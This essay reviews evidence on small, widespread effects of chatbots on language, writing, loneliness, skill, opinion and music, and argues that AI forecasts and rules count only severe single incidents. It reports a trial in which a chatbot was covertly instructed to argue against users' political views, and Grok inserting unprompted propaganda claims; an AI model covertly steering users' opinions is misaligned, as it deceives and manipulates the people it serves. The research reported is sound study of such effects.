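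OpenAI publishes monthly figures from a sample of a million messages. Rijo (2026) reviewed all of them in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. Between July 2024 and September 2026, help with programming, maths and data also fell, from 13.5 to 4.6 percent of requests, and work-related requests of all kinds fell from 51.6 to 32.2 percent. Practical advice, such as how to fix something or get fit, is now the largest category at 28.1 percent. Pictures and other media rose from 2 to 8.8 percent.

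These are shares of a fast-growing total. Chatterji and colleagues found that work messages more than tripled in the year to June 2025 even as their share fell, so a smaller share for writing doesn't mean that people write less with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) also leaves out company accounts and Codex, the firm's programming tool, which some programmers have presumably switched to. The sample excludes anyone under 18, although much of the worry about chatbots is about teenagers.

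Outsiders can check these figures only against small samples. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used chat histories donated by 300 users, 71 percent of whom named learning and education as a main use. All had at least 100 conversations, so the study offers little evidence about occasional users. A second study called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) examines conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, but its participants were online gig workers and don't represent their countries.

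A Pew survey found that 49 percent of US adults use chatbots, up from 33 percent two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 percent in March 2026 to 19 percent in August.

None of this is an effect yet by Gilfillan's definition. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to fix a dripping tap might otherwise have watched a video, called a plumber or phoned their father, and the message would look the same in each case. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) reports that in June 2025, 4.5 percent of American adults told the Census Bureau that someone in their household had used AI instead of hiring a person. No comparable survey question seems to have covered using AI instead of asking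 a relative.

Since July 2025, ordinary ChatGPT subscribers have also had an agent that can send emails or buy things for them. No study appears to have measured what households do differently because of such agents.

### Words that people picked up from ChatGPT

Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, such as "delve", far more often than people did, and "delve" soon spread through scientific writing. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues (2025) examined 15 million biomedical abstracts and estimated from the excess of such words that at least 13.5 percent of those published in 2024 had been processed with a chatbot. Scientists can paste in these words without adopting them, so the estimate measures chatbot use rather than a change in their own vocabulary.

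Unscripted speech is a better test because speakers can't paste AI-generated text into it. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for the same words in podcasts. They have since extended the work to about 825,000 episodes up to April 2026. They used software to discard episodes that sounded scripted.

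To estimate how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never appeared, they took words that the chatbot neither favours nor avoids. They then mixed these words in whatever proportions best matched the monthly use of "delve" before the release:

effect = share of episodes containing "delve" − share predicted from the other words

A year to eighteen months after the release, "delve" appeared about 44 percent more often than predicted in science and technology podcasts, about 30 percent more often in education and business podcasts, and 9 percent more often in a general sample. In sports podcasts it appeared slightly less often than predicted. Its use fell after mid-2024, and in the last six months of the data it was 35 percent below the prediction in the general sample. People had learned to recognise "delve" as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less.

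The team also tested the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most. Thirteen clearly rose in use, two clearly fell, and the other 21 showed no clear change. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have remained more common. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not decline.

An experiment with 496 people suggests how chatbots' word choices can carry over into people's speech. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, for example "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

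It is therefore fairly well established that ChatGPT changed which words some English-speaking podcasters used. The change is tiny for a listener, since "delve" was uncommon to begin with, and the change in that word's use lasted about two years. It is too early to judge whether chatbots are changing anything deeper, such as how people argue or tell a story. Yakura and colleagues raised the possibility but measured only words.

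### Better stories that resemble one another

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some wrote alone, and others could get one idea or up to five from a chatbot. Readers who didn't know which was which rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative and better written, and the gains went mostly to the least creative writers. But the stories with AI ideas were about 10 percent more similar to one another than those people wrote alone.

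This is an almost typical diffuse effect. Each writer has a better story and no reason to complain, and the narrowing is noticeable only to someone who reads all the stories.

Later experiments have found narrowing in other settings. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) gave 118 people in India and the United States writing tasks about their own culture, such as describing a favourite food or festival. AI suggestions moved the Indians' writing towards American style, and the Americans saved more time than the Indians did. In two experiments with 1,100 people, Harsh Kumar and colleagues (2025) found that those who had worked with a chatbot did better while they had it, but tended to do worse than people who had never had it when everyone finished the task alone.

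These experiments have shown that people's writing becomes more alike when a chatbot supplies ideas or phrases. They lasted about an hour at most, so they don't show whether people who use a chatbot all year write more alike when they work without it. The writers in Doshi and Hauser's study also all used the same model. People who use different models, or who give them very different instructions, may converge less.

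### Company

In Chatterji's count, 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages were about relationships or personal reflection. At 18 billion messages a week, that is about 340 million. The count does not include apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which exist mainly for companionship.

In the best-known trial, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to versions of ChatGPT that differed in voice and in the kind of conversation they invited, and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. On average, participants ended up slightly less lonely but spent a little less time with other people. Those who chose to talk to it longest were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable.

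Newspapers mostly reported that last finding, which is the weakest. Participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may simply have talked more, as may have happened with the heavy internet users in Pittsburgh. The average change is also hard to interpret because every group used a chatbot, so there is no way to tell how lonely the same people would have been after four weeks without one.

In another trial, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (2025) had 183 people either chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot made no significant difference to their social lives or relationships. People who thought of the chatbot as more human reported that it affected how they got on with family and friends, but this again compares people who differed to start with. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran larger trials, with more than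 3,500 people, using chatbots tuned to seek a closer or more distant relationship with the user. After a month of conversations, they found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. People enjoyed the relationship-seeking chatbots less over time, yet showed growing signs of attachment to them.

The effect of chatbots on loneliness is disputed, but over three or four weeks it looks close to zero for the average volunteer. Guingrich and Graziano's trial was too small to detect an effect near the 0.09 standard deviations that Allcott found for leaving Facebook. The trials provide little evidence about lonely people who choose a companion app and use it for two years. Their results may also become outdated quickly, as those of the first internet studies did, because the chatbots of 2026 talk and remember much better than those of early 2025.

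### Skill

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera, at four centres in Poland. At the end of 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen, and then used it on some dates and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system arrived, to see whether the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, on their own.

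| | Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per thousand unaided examinations than before. The obvious explanation is that they had come to rely on the highlighted boxes and looked less carefully without them.

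But the third row is a problem for that explanation. Doctors using AI also found fewer adenomas than doctors had found before it arrived, although randomised trials have generally shown that such systems raise detection. Something else may have lowered both figures, such as a heavier workload or a change in which patients came. The centres did 795 examinations in the three months before the change and 1,382 in the three months after. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything, and the doctors knew when they had the AI. The loss of skill is disputed for now, and it deserves a trial in which some doctors at each centre work without AI throughout.

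The evidence from schools is firmer. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary pupils different kinds of help in maths practice. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than pupils with only their books, but 17 percent worse in the exam that followed, when nobody had a chatbot. Pupils whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers had more than double that practice gain and did about as well in the exam as the pupils with books. So it is reasonably well established that pupils learn less when a chatbot does the exercise for them, though this result comes from one school over a few lessons.

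### Opinion

Political persuasion has the best-designed study of any effect here, and its main finding is close to null. In 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball. Many people then worried that a company could steer its users more subtly than that. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service to find out. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and let them get used to the service for four weeks. Then they assigned 3,160 of them at random to one of three groups:

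- an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks
- a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's own view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally
- an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, followed by one conversation that openly argued against the user's view

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, these shifts equal about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The plausible range for the smaller shift is −1.6 to 3.7 points, so covert argument could have had no effect on votes.

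Basic income came up in only 3.4 percent of the treated group's conversations with the covert chatbot, although the researchers had chosen the topic because it touches on jobs, money and AI. After five weeks, only a third of those users had encountered it. The team then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40 percent still never encountered it. Users who heard the argument more often weren't more persuaded, perhaps because a passing mention is a weak argument. The covert chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

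Some users noticed. People in the covert group were a little more likely to call the service biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried this would probably lose some customers and gain very little influence.

The 21 points are a poor measure of the size of the danger for two reasons. First, people answered the questions immediately after the conversation, and persuasion usually fades. In a side experiment by the same team on attitudes to social media, about 60 percent of the effect was left after three weeks. At that rate, about 13 of the 21 points would remain. Second, the figure applies only to people who have such a conversation. For open arguments to move a whole population by 1 point, roughly one person in 21 would need to have such a conversation. Political talk with chatbots mostly involves looking things up or working on a document, according to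 *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In late September 2026, weeks before the American midterm elections, only about 0.5 percent of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, concerned elections or voting.

Velez and colleagues list limits that could have raised or lowered the effect they measured. Paying people to have ten conversations a week and choosing a subject on which few Americans have firm views should both have helped the chatbot persuade. But the chatbot's instructions were restrained, users knew they were in a study, and a company could train a model to persuade instead of just instructing it. An open argument with a chatbot can change minds in the short run, but the trial is good evidence that quiet nudges on one issue do little over two months. Nobody has yet tested a slant across every topic over several years, which would be closer to what Coughlin's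 listeners got from the radio.

### Music

Deezer, a French streaming service, has counted AI-generated uploads since January 2025. That August they made up about a fifth of new tracks. By April 2026 they were 44 percent, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that by October the service was receiving nearly 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days.

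AI tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer, and in 2025 up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent, usually generated by software that plays tracks repeatedly to collect royalties. If the fraud share is still 85 percent, people choose AI music for roughly one in 200 to one in 700 streams on the platform.

These figures are a reasonable guide to uploads but a poor one to taste. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, so its customers hear fewer of them than they otherwise would. The company also sells its detection software, which it acknowledged in 2025 could recognise only certain generators, so the software will have missed some tracks. Manuel Moussallam, Deezer's head of research, told Michigan Public (2025) that his team had wondered whether young people would switch to AI music and had seen no sign of it.

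Some people may be listening to AI-generated music without knowing it. In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 74 percent of streaming users across eight countries thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57 percent brought at least one fully AI-generated track. The two groups aren't the same people, and one track in a library of hundreds is not much of a change in taste. In an earlier survey, 97 percent failed to tell two AI songs from a human one, so few listeners could be sure of noticing such a track.

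The flood of uploads is established. It is too early to judge whether AI is changing what people like to hear, and so far nothing suggests a large shift.

### Records that happened to exist

The findings on speech and on colonoscopies both depended on records that people had kept for other reasons. Podcasters leave old episodes online, so Yakura's team could count words in episodes going back to 2017. The team transcribed every episode again with a single program because "um" suddenly became more common in YouTube's own transcripts around May 2020, probably because YouTube had changed its software. The Polish centres had figures from before the AI arrived because the share of patients in whom a doctor finds an adenoma is a standard measure of quality.

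Researchers studying AI's effects on companionship, writing and opinion had to create their own baselines by testing or questioning volunteers on the first day of a trial. These baselines are enough to compare one group with another. But most of the trials began in 2024 or later, when many volunteers were already using chatbots, so the baselines don't show what people were like before chatbots.

Even the podcast comparison will be hard to repeat. For about eighteen months, GPT-3.5 supplied most of the chatbot text that people read, and its odd vocabulary made its influence easy to trace. People now use many models from several companies, so a word that spreads in 2027 could have come from any of them.

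## Which effects do AI forecasts and impact assessments leave unwatched?

No forecaster or regulator had asked anyone to keep the records that revealed ChatGPT's influence on speech. Forecasters could name the habits worth recording, and governments could require companies to track changes in them. But forecasters mostly ask when machines will reach some ability, and people who write AI rules mostly ask about deaths, breaches and damage.

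### What the forecasters ask

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), one of the most discussed AI forecasts, is a story that follows a fictional company month by month as its AI systems take over its research. Kokotajlo and colleagues belong to the AI Futures Project, an American research group, and describe their goal as "predictive accuracy".

AI 2027 has only a few lines on household life. Personal assistants order burritos and, according to a footnote, people let them make small purchases without asking. In July 2027, the scenario's main AI company releases a cheap and powerful model. The scenario says that 10 percent of Americans, mostly young, then consider an AI "a close friend", before turning to start-ups in the next sentence.

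The prediction about friends is still better than most of what forecasters wrote about television, because it gives a share, a date and an age group. It may also come true. A May 2026 survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27 percent of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with chatbots. If 37 percent of those people called a chatbot a close friend, the share among online adults would already be 10 percent. But counting these friendships only measures how people use chatbots, not the effects of that use.

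The group has since scored its forecasts for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared predictions with actual results for coding scores, the length of task an AI can complete, revenue, company valuation, computing power and the speed-up of AI research. None of these six measures covers how people spend their evenings. They found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent.

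The group's November update, which is about when AI will automate AI research, does not cover everyday effects either. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI research to be automated in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. If they are right, it is reasonable for them to spend little time on bedtimes. But their forecast would also imply an enormous change in office workers' ordinary workdays, which they do not describe.

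The Forecasting Research Institute, which specialises in collecting and scoring predictions, has surveyed a panel of AI experts about once a month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three surveys, to which 339 experts contributed. Two of the 18 questions were about daily life, fairly strictly defined, or four if we include those on driverless taxi rides and the share of working hours that involve AI.

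One of the two questions asked what share of American adults would use AI for companionship at least once a day. The median expert expected a rise from 6 percent in 2025 to 15 percent by 2030 and 30 percent by 2040. The organisers could ask this because a national poll had already measured the 2025 share. The other question asked what share of school lessons would involve AI tutoring tools. Murphy and colleagues dropped it because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

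Questions about events are much easier to settle because events can be dated. The panel's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's AI to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

Later surveys came closer to everyday life. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 68 percent of experts expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, as do 51 percent of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments. These percentages count how many people expect a decline, but respondents didn't have to estimate its size. Someone checking in 2046 would also have to decide what makes a relationship meaningful.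 The 1933 radio list had the same weakness.

In the survey on the benefits of AI described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert thought American chatbot users would on average want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026. This amount measures how much people want a product, which can differ from how the product affects them, as Allcott's Facebook trial showed.

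The other question was about life satisfaction worldwide, which averaged 5.44 out of 10 in 2025. Forecasters expected it to be about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI advanced. Many pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic had barely changed the average, so it is unlikely to reflect a change in how people spend their evenings.

Elon University, which had helped run the surveys about life in 2020, did focus on people. For the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Experts' views on being human in 2035* (2025), 301 experts judged how AI would affect 12 human traits by 2035, including empathy, mental well-being and the capacity for deep thought. Most expected mainly negative change in all but curiosity, decision-making and creativity. On trust in shared values, 48 percent expected more negative than positive change, 10 percent expected the reverse, and 24 percent expected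 a fairly equal mixture. American adults were more pessimistic in Elon University's *Americans expect AI to harm many essential human abilities by 2035*, expecting more harm than good on all 12 traits.

The Elon researchers also invited experts to imagine people's "daily lives" in 2035, in an accompanying essay question reprinted in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Essays Part III*. But an expert who thinks empathy will decline hasn't predicted any behaviour that a survey could record, such as how often people visit a sick friend.

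| Forecast | What it covers | Items about daily life |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, scored predictions for 2025 | 6 kinds of number | None |
| Expert panel, surveys 1 to 3 | 18 questions | 2, one of them discarded |
| Expert panel, survey 8 (timelines and impact) | About 6 subjects | 1, on four human abilities |
| Expert panel, survey 9 (major risks) | About 6 subjects | None |
| Expert panel, survey 10 (benefits) | 5 subjects | 2 |
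| Elon University on 2035 | 12 traits | All 12 loosely, none as a habit with a size |

By this rough count, about 5 of the panel's 35 questions in these six surveys touch on daily life. The surveys in between are unlikely to raise the share much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth as being about AI research, company valuations, hiring and infrastructure. The other three covered security, the economy and robotics.

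### When slow change is the danger

Some writers on catastrophic risk expect the damage to come gradually. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government without any single breakthrough in AI. Employers listen to workers partly because they need them, governments depend on citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and culture has so far needed human authors and audiences. If AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people. Change in one area can speed up change in another, for example when companies that no longer need workers lobby for laws that suit them.

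This is a derivative effect in Ogburn's sense, and each step could be diffuse. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts such dangers into types, likewise describes a gradual loss of control with no single defining event. But Kulveit and colleagues focus on who holds power. In their argument, talking to a chatbot instead of a neighbour matters because it is a small step towards a society that no longer needs people, not because it leaves the neighbour lonelier. Their evidence is mostly reasoning about incentives, and they call for more data. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

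Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) reject that picture in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations and laws change slowly even when inventions arrive fast. They think ordinary harms such as unfair decisions, weaker trust and a poorer press matter more than catastrophes, and that there is time to respond to them. They also distinguish trying a tool from reorganising one's work or life around it, so the fact that more than a billion people were using ChatGPT within four years does not by itself contradict their argument.

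Small changes are worth watching if Kulveit and colleagues are right that they may add up to something irreversible, or if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that they are most of what AI will do. Neither paper gives a numerical forecast for any household habit.

### What the rules count as harm

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and banks and insurers that score customers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use certain "high-risk" systems. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harms those groups face, how people will supervise it and what will happen if something goes wrong. Lawmakers originally set the duty to start in August 2026 and later agreed to delay it until December 2027.

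Under the EU AI Act, a welfare office that uses AI to check claims will have to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights, but nobody has to do this for a woman who talks to ChatGPT at home every night. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, exams, credit, policing and migration, but not companionship. The duty also falls on the organisation that uses the system, and the Act's definition leaves out people who use AI for personal purposes.

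The Act's reporting rule concerns a "serious incident", meaning that an AI system directly or indirectly led to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. This test is sensible for a hospital scanner that misses a tumour, but it requires an identifiable patient.

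The Act's ban on manipulative AI comes closer to covering diffuse effects, since its preamble mentions harms that "may be accumulated over time". However, the ban applies only if a system materially distorts people's behaviour by manipulative or deceptive means and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm, and a chatbot that is simply pleasant company meets neither condition.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers the developers of the most powerful models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The Forecasting Research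 Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) sets a similar threshold for its panel, defining a major harm event as at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damages.

Another Californian law, SB 243, does require operators of companion chatbots to report a count. From July 2027, they must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. These reports will show how often users seemed to be in danger, but not whether users were going out less.

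By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals for frontier AI, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This liability might not cover someone whose own habits had drifted, because that person is not obviously a third party.

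Companies' own frameworks are narrower still. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets the dangers it tests for before a release. To be tracked, a risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the same revision, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked categories, and it now handles persuasion through its usage rules. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, but only for harm on a severe scale.

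System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, now often include tests of how a model answers someone who is suicidal, deluded or emotionally dependent on it. These tests are useful and have probably made chatbots safer, but they measure what the model writes in a test conversation, not how it affects a user over the next six months.

ISO/IEC 42005, a voluntary international standard from 2025, is the broadest of these documents. It gives organisations guidance on assessing how an AI system, including its foreseeable misuse, may affect individuals, groups and society, and on repeating the assessment over the system's life. An assessment could cover gradual effects on sleep or conversation, but a company that follows the standard decides which effects to examine and how closely.

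Two public collections record AI harms after they happen. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, accepts reports of alleged harms or near harms in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses a wider definition that includes a "series of events" and harm to communities, so a gradual loss of companionship could qualify on paper. However, the OECD's monitor finds incidents by scanning news stories, which rarely cover changes that nobody has noticed.

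| Rule or collection | What has to happen | What a diffuse effect lacks |
|---|---|---|
| EU rights assessment | An organisation starts to use a high-risk system | The organisation, when people use AI at home |
| EU serious incident | Serious harm with a likely causal link | A traceable case |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people or $1 billion, in one incident | The single incident |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Thousands of deaths or similar damage, sudden or irreversible | Severity and suddenness |
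| AI Incident Database | An alleged harm or near harm | A report |
| OECD monitor | An event or series of events with harm | A news story |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | An organisation chooses to assess | Nothing, if the organisation looks |

### A small shift among a billion people

An invented example shows how much harm these definitions could miss. Suppose a billion people use chatbots, and their scores for some harm, such as depressive symptoms, follow a bell curve. Doctors consider anyone more than 2 standard deviations above the average ill. Now suppose chatbots worsen everyone's score by 0.05 standard deviations, which is less than the effect Braghieri and colleagues found for Facebook on American campuses.

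share beyond the cut-off before = 2.28 percent

share beyond the cut-off after = 2.56 percent

The difference is 0.28 percentage points, or about 2.8 million people. Hardly anyone would notice a change in themselves, because a shift of 0.05 standard deviations moves a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd.

Nobody could say who the 2.8 million were, either. After the shift about 25.6 million people would be ill, of whom 22.8 million would have been ill anyway. If a doctor picked one patient at random, the chance that the chatbot had made the difference would be

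2.8 ÷ 25.6 = 11 percent

or one in nine. A provider could honestly decide that no single case had a likely causal link. It could reach the same decision 25.6 million times and report nothing.

Counting cases is also a poor way to detect the shift. A trial needs about 6,300 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in average scores. It needs about 46,000 in each to detect the same shift as a rise in the share of people who are ill, from 2.28 to 2.56 percent. Even the smaller trial would be more than ten times the size of the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues.

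The reasoning comes from the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose. His *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985) showed that many people at low risk can produce more illness than a few people at high risk. His example was Down's syndrome. The risk is much higher for older mothers, but women under 30 had so many more babies that they gave birth to about half of the affected children. In 1990 he and Simon Day compared 52 populations in 32 countries and found that the share of people with high blood pressure rose closely with the population's average blood pressure. The same held for obesity and heavy drinking. Rose concluded that doctors who treat only the sickest people do not address the cause of much of the sickness.

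The example assumes that chatbots shift everyone equally, which may not be true. If they badly harmed one user in a thousand and nobody else, incident reports would be the right tool. The shift could also be an improvement. An improvement of 0.05 standard deviations would spare about 2.6 million people from illness, but incident databases don't record people who didn't become ill.

### The case for narrow rules

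Lawmakers have good reason to write rules that put severe harms first, because those harms are urgent. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62 percent chance of a major AI harm event by 2050, and a 10 percent chance, if AI advances rapidly, of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. A state office with a few specialists should read reports about biological weapons before reports about everyday effects such as changes in bedtimes.

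Broad duties also tend to produce long documents. American agencies have had to assess the environmental effects of major projects since 1970, and a government review found that the average final statement was more than 600 pages long and that the process took about four and a half years. A closer comparison is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires large social networks and search engines to assess "systemic risks" every year, including serious consequences for users' physical and mental well-being. When the companies published their first assessments in late 2024, civil-society groups complained that the reports described safety measures at length but gave little data on whether users were harmed.

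The objection from liberty is that a government should not decide how much people ought to talk to their neighbours. The people who worried about radio wanted to protect conversation, though some just disliked jazz. Rose warned that when a measure brings each person only a small benefit, a small drawback can outweigh it. A rule that made chatbots slightly less useful for a billion people would also have a diffuse effect that nobody would report.

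The argument about priorities is convincing for emergency offices but much less so for governments as a whole. The two tasks hardly compete, since a specialist in biological weapons would not be the person running a sleep survey. The complaint about vagueness is fair, but it applies to asking companies to describe "effects on society" in their own words. A required yearly report of three or four agreed figures, such as how many hours the most active tenth of users spend in conversation, would be short and easy to check. The Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers request platforms' data, so people with no product to defend have a chance to test the companies' descriptions.

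The hardest objection to answer is that measuring these effects could threaten people's liberty. Governments already measure unemployment, drinking and time with friends without telling anyone what to do about them, so measurement alone doesn't amount to control. Still, figures create pressure to act. Australia's age limit followed years of published research on teenagers and social media, and people who dislike that law have a reason to be wary of new statistics. People's answers to the objection probably depend on whether they think officials without figures would leave people alone or act anyway on the most frightening story.

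### How single cases stand in for an average

That is roughly how OpenAI came under pressure. Eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, as Florida had done in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states. The company also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits.

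These cases have what the incident definitions require, namely people, dates and often a written record of the conversation. In one of the earliest, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. The company introduced parental controls the following month. In October it published an estimate that 0.15 percent of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million of 800 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week.

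So the cases did lead to a figure for the whole population of users, which no reporting rule had required. But the figure can't show what ChatGPT did to them. About 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. If users were typical of everyone else, which is only a crude assumption, then among a billion of them one would expect

1,000,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 90,000 deaths a year

even if chatbots had no effect at all. A chatbot that raised the rate by 1 percent would add 900 deaths, and one that lowered it by 1 percent would prevent 900. A dozen lawsuits are compatible with either. Families can sue over a death, whereas people who felt better after a conversation at three in the morning have no reason to go to court, and most of them will never appear in a news story.

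The lawsuits can still be sound. A company can be responsible for what its product told one boy whatever the average effect, and the states' claim that OpenAI misled the public doesn't depend on an average. But when newspapers and legislators treat these cases as a measure of how chatbots affect people in general, the remedies are designed for cases like these. Age checks, crisis referrals and parental controls may save lives, but they would do little about a shift of 0.05 standard deviations among adults who were never in a crisis.

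Courts can deal with harm measured as an average across many people. In the 1990s American states sued cigarette companies over the cost of treating smokers, using statistical estimates of how much of the states' medical spending was due to smoking. They didn't have to prove which patient's lung cancer came from cigarettes, and the companies agreed in 1998 to pay more than $200 billion over 25 years. Those estimates drew on studies that had compared smokers with non-smokers for decades. No study has yet followed chatbot users and non-users for even the four years that ChatGPT has existed.

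## Can scenario work catch what forecasts miss?

AI forecasters ask little about home life partly because they need a specific event to assign a probability to. Scenario writers can describe daily life without one. A forecaster might give a 60 percent chance that a third of American households will have a personal AI agent by 2030, while a scenario writer assumes the agents exist and describes an ordinary day in one of those households. The writer claims only that the story is plausible, so the story can be useful even if nothing quite like it happens.

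Scenarios and forecasts overlap in practice. AI 2027 is a story, but its writers wanted it to be accurate. *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023) uses an existing classification that divides scenarios into those about what will happen, what can happen, and how to reach a chosen goal. Scenarios about what can happen are the most likely to reveal effects that nobody has listed.

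### A family with an agent

Jerome Glenn devised one of the most widely used techniques, the futures wheel, as a graduate student in 1971. He describes it as structured brainstorming (*The Futures Wheel*, 2021), and the UN Development Programme still teaches it (*Introduction to the Futures Wheel*). A group writes a trend in the middle of a sheet of paper and draws spokes to its direct consequences. The leader then tells everyone to forget the middle of the sheet and say what follows from each consequence. Their answers form a second ring, and the group can go on to a third.

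Suppose some parents do this for an agent that keeps the family calendar, orders food and answers messages. Their sheet might include these invented entries, with an extra column for standards of behaviour that could shift.

| Direct change | What might follow | Standard that might shift |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders the food | Fewer trips to the shop and fewer chance meetings there | Whether running out of milk is anyone's fault |
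| It arranges children's visits with other families' agents | Parents stop ringing one another, and one parent has far less to remember | Whether an unexpected call is friendly or rude |
| It drafts messages to relatives | Grandparents get more messages and fewer calls | Whether a message shows that the sender was thinking of them |
| It answers questions all evening | Teenagers ask their parents less, and homework causes fewer rows | What people expect a parent to know |

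Telling the group to forget the technology in the middle of the sheet is useful because a group discussing parents who no longer ring one another has to think about the parents. Sarnoff and the videotex planners kept returning to what the machine could deliver.

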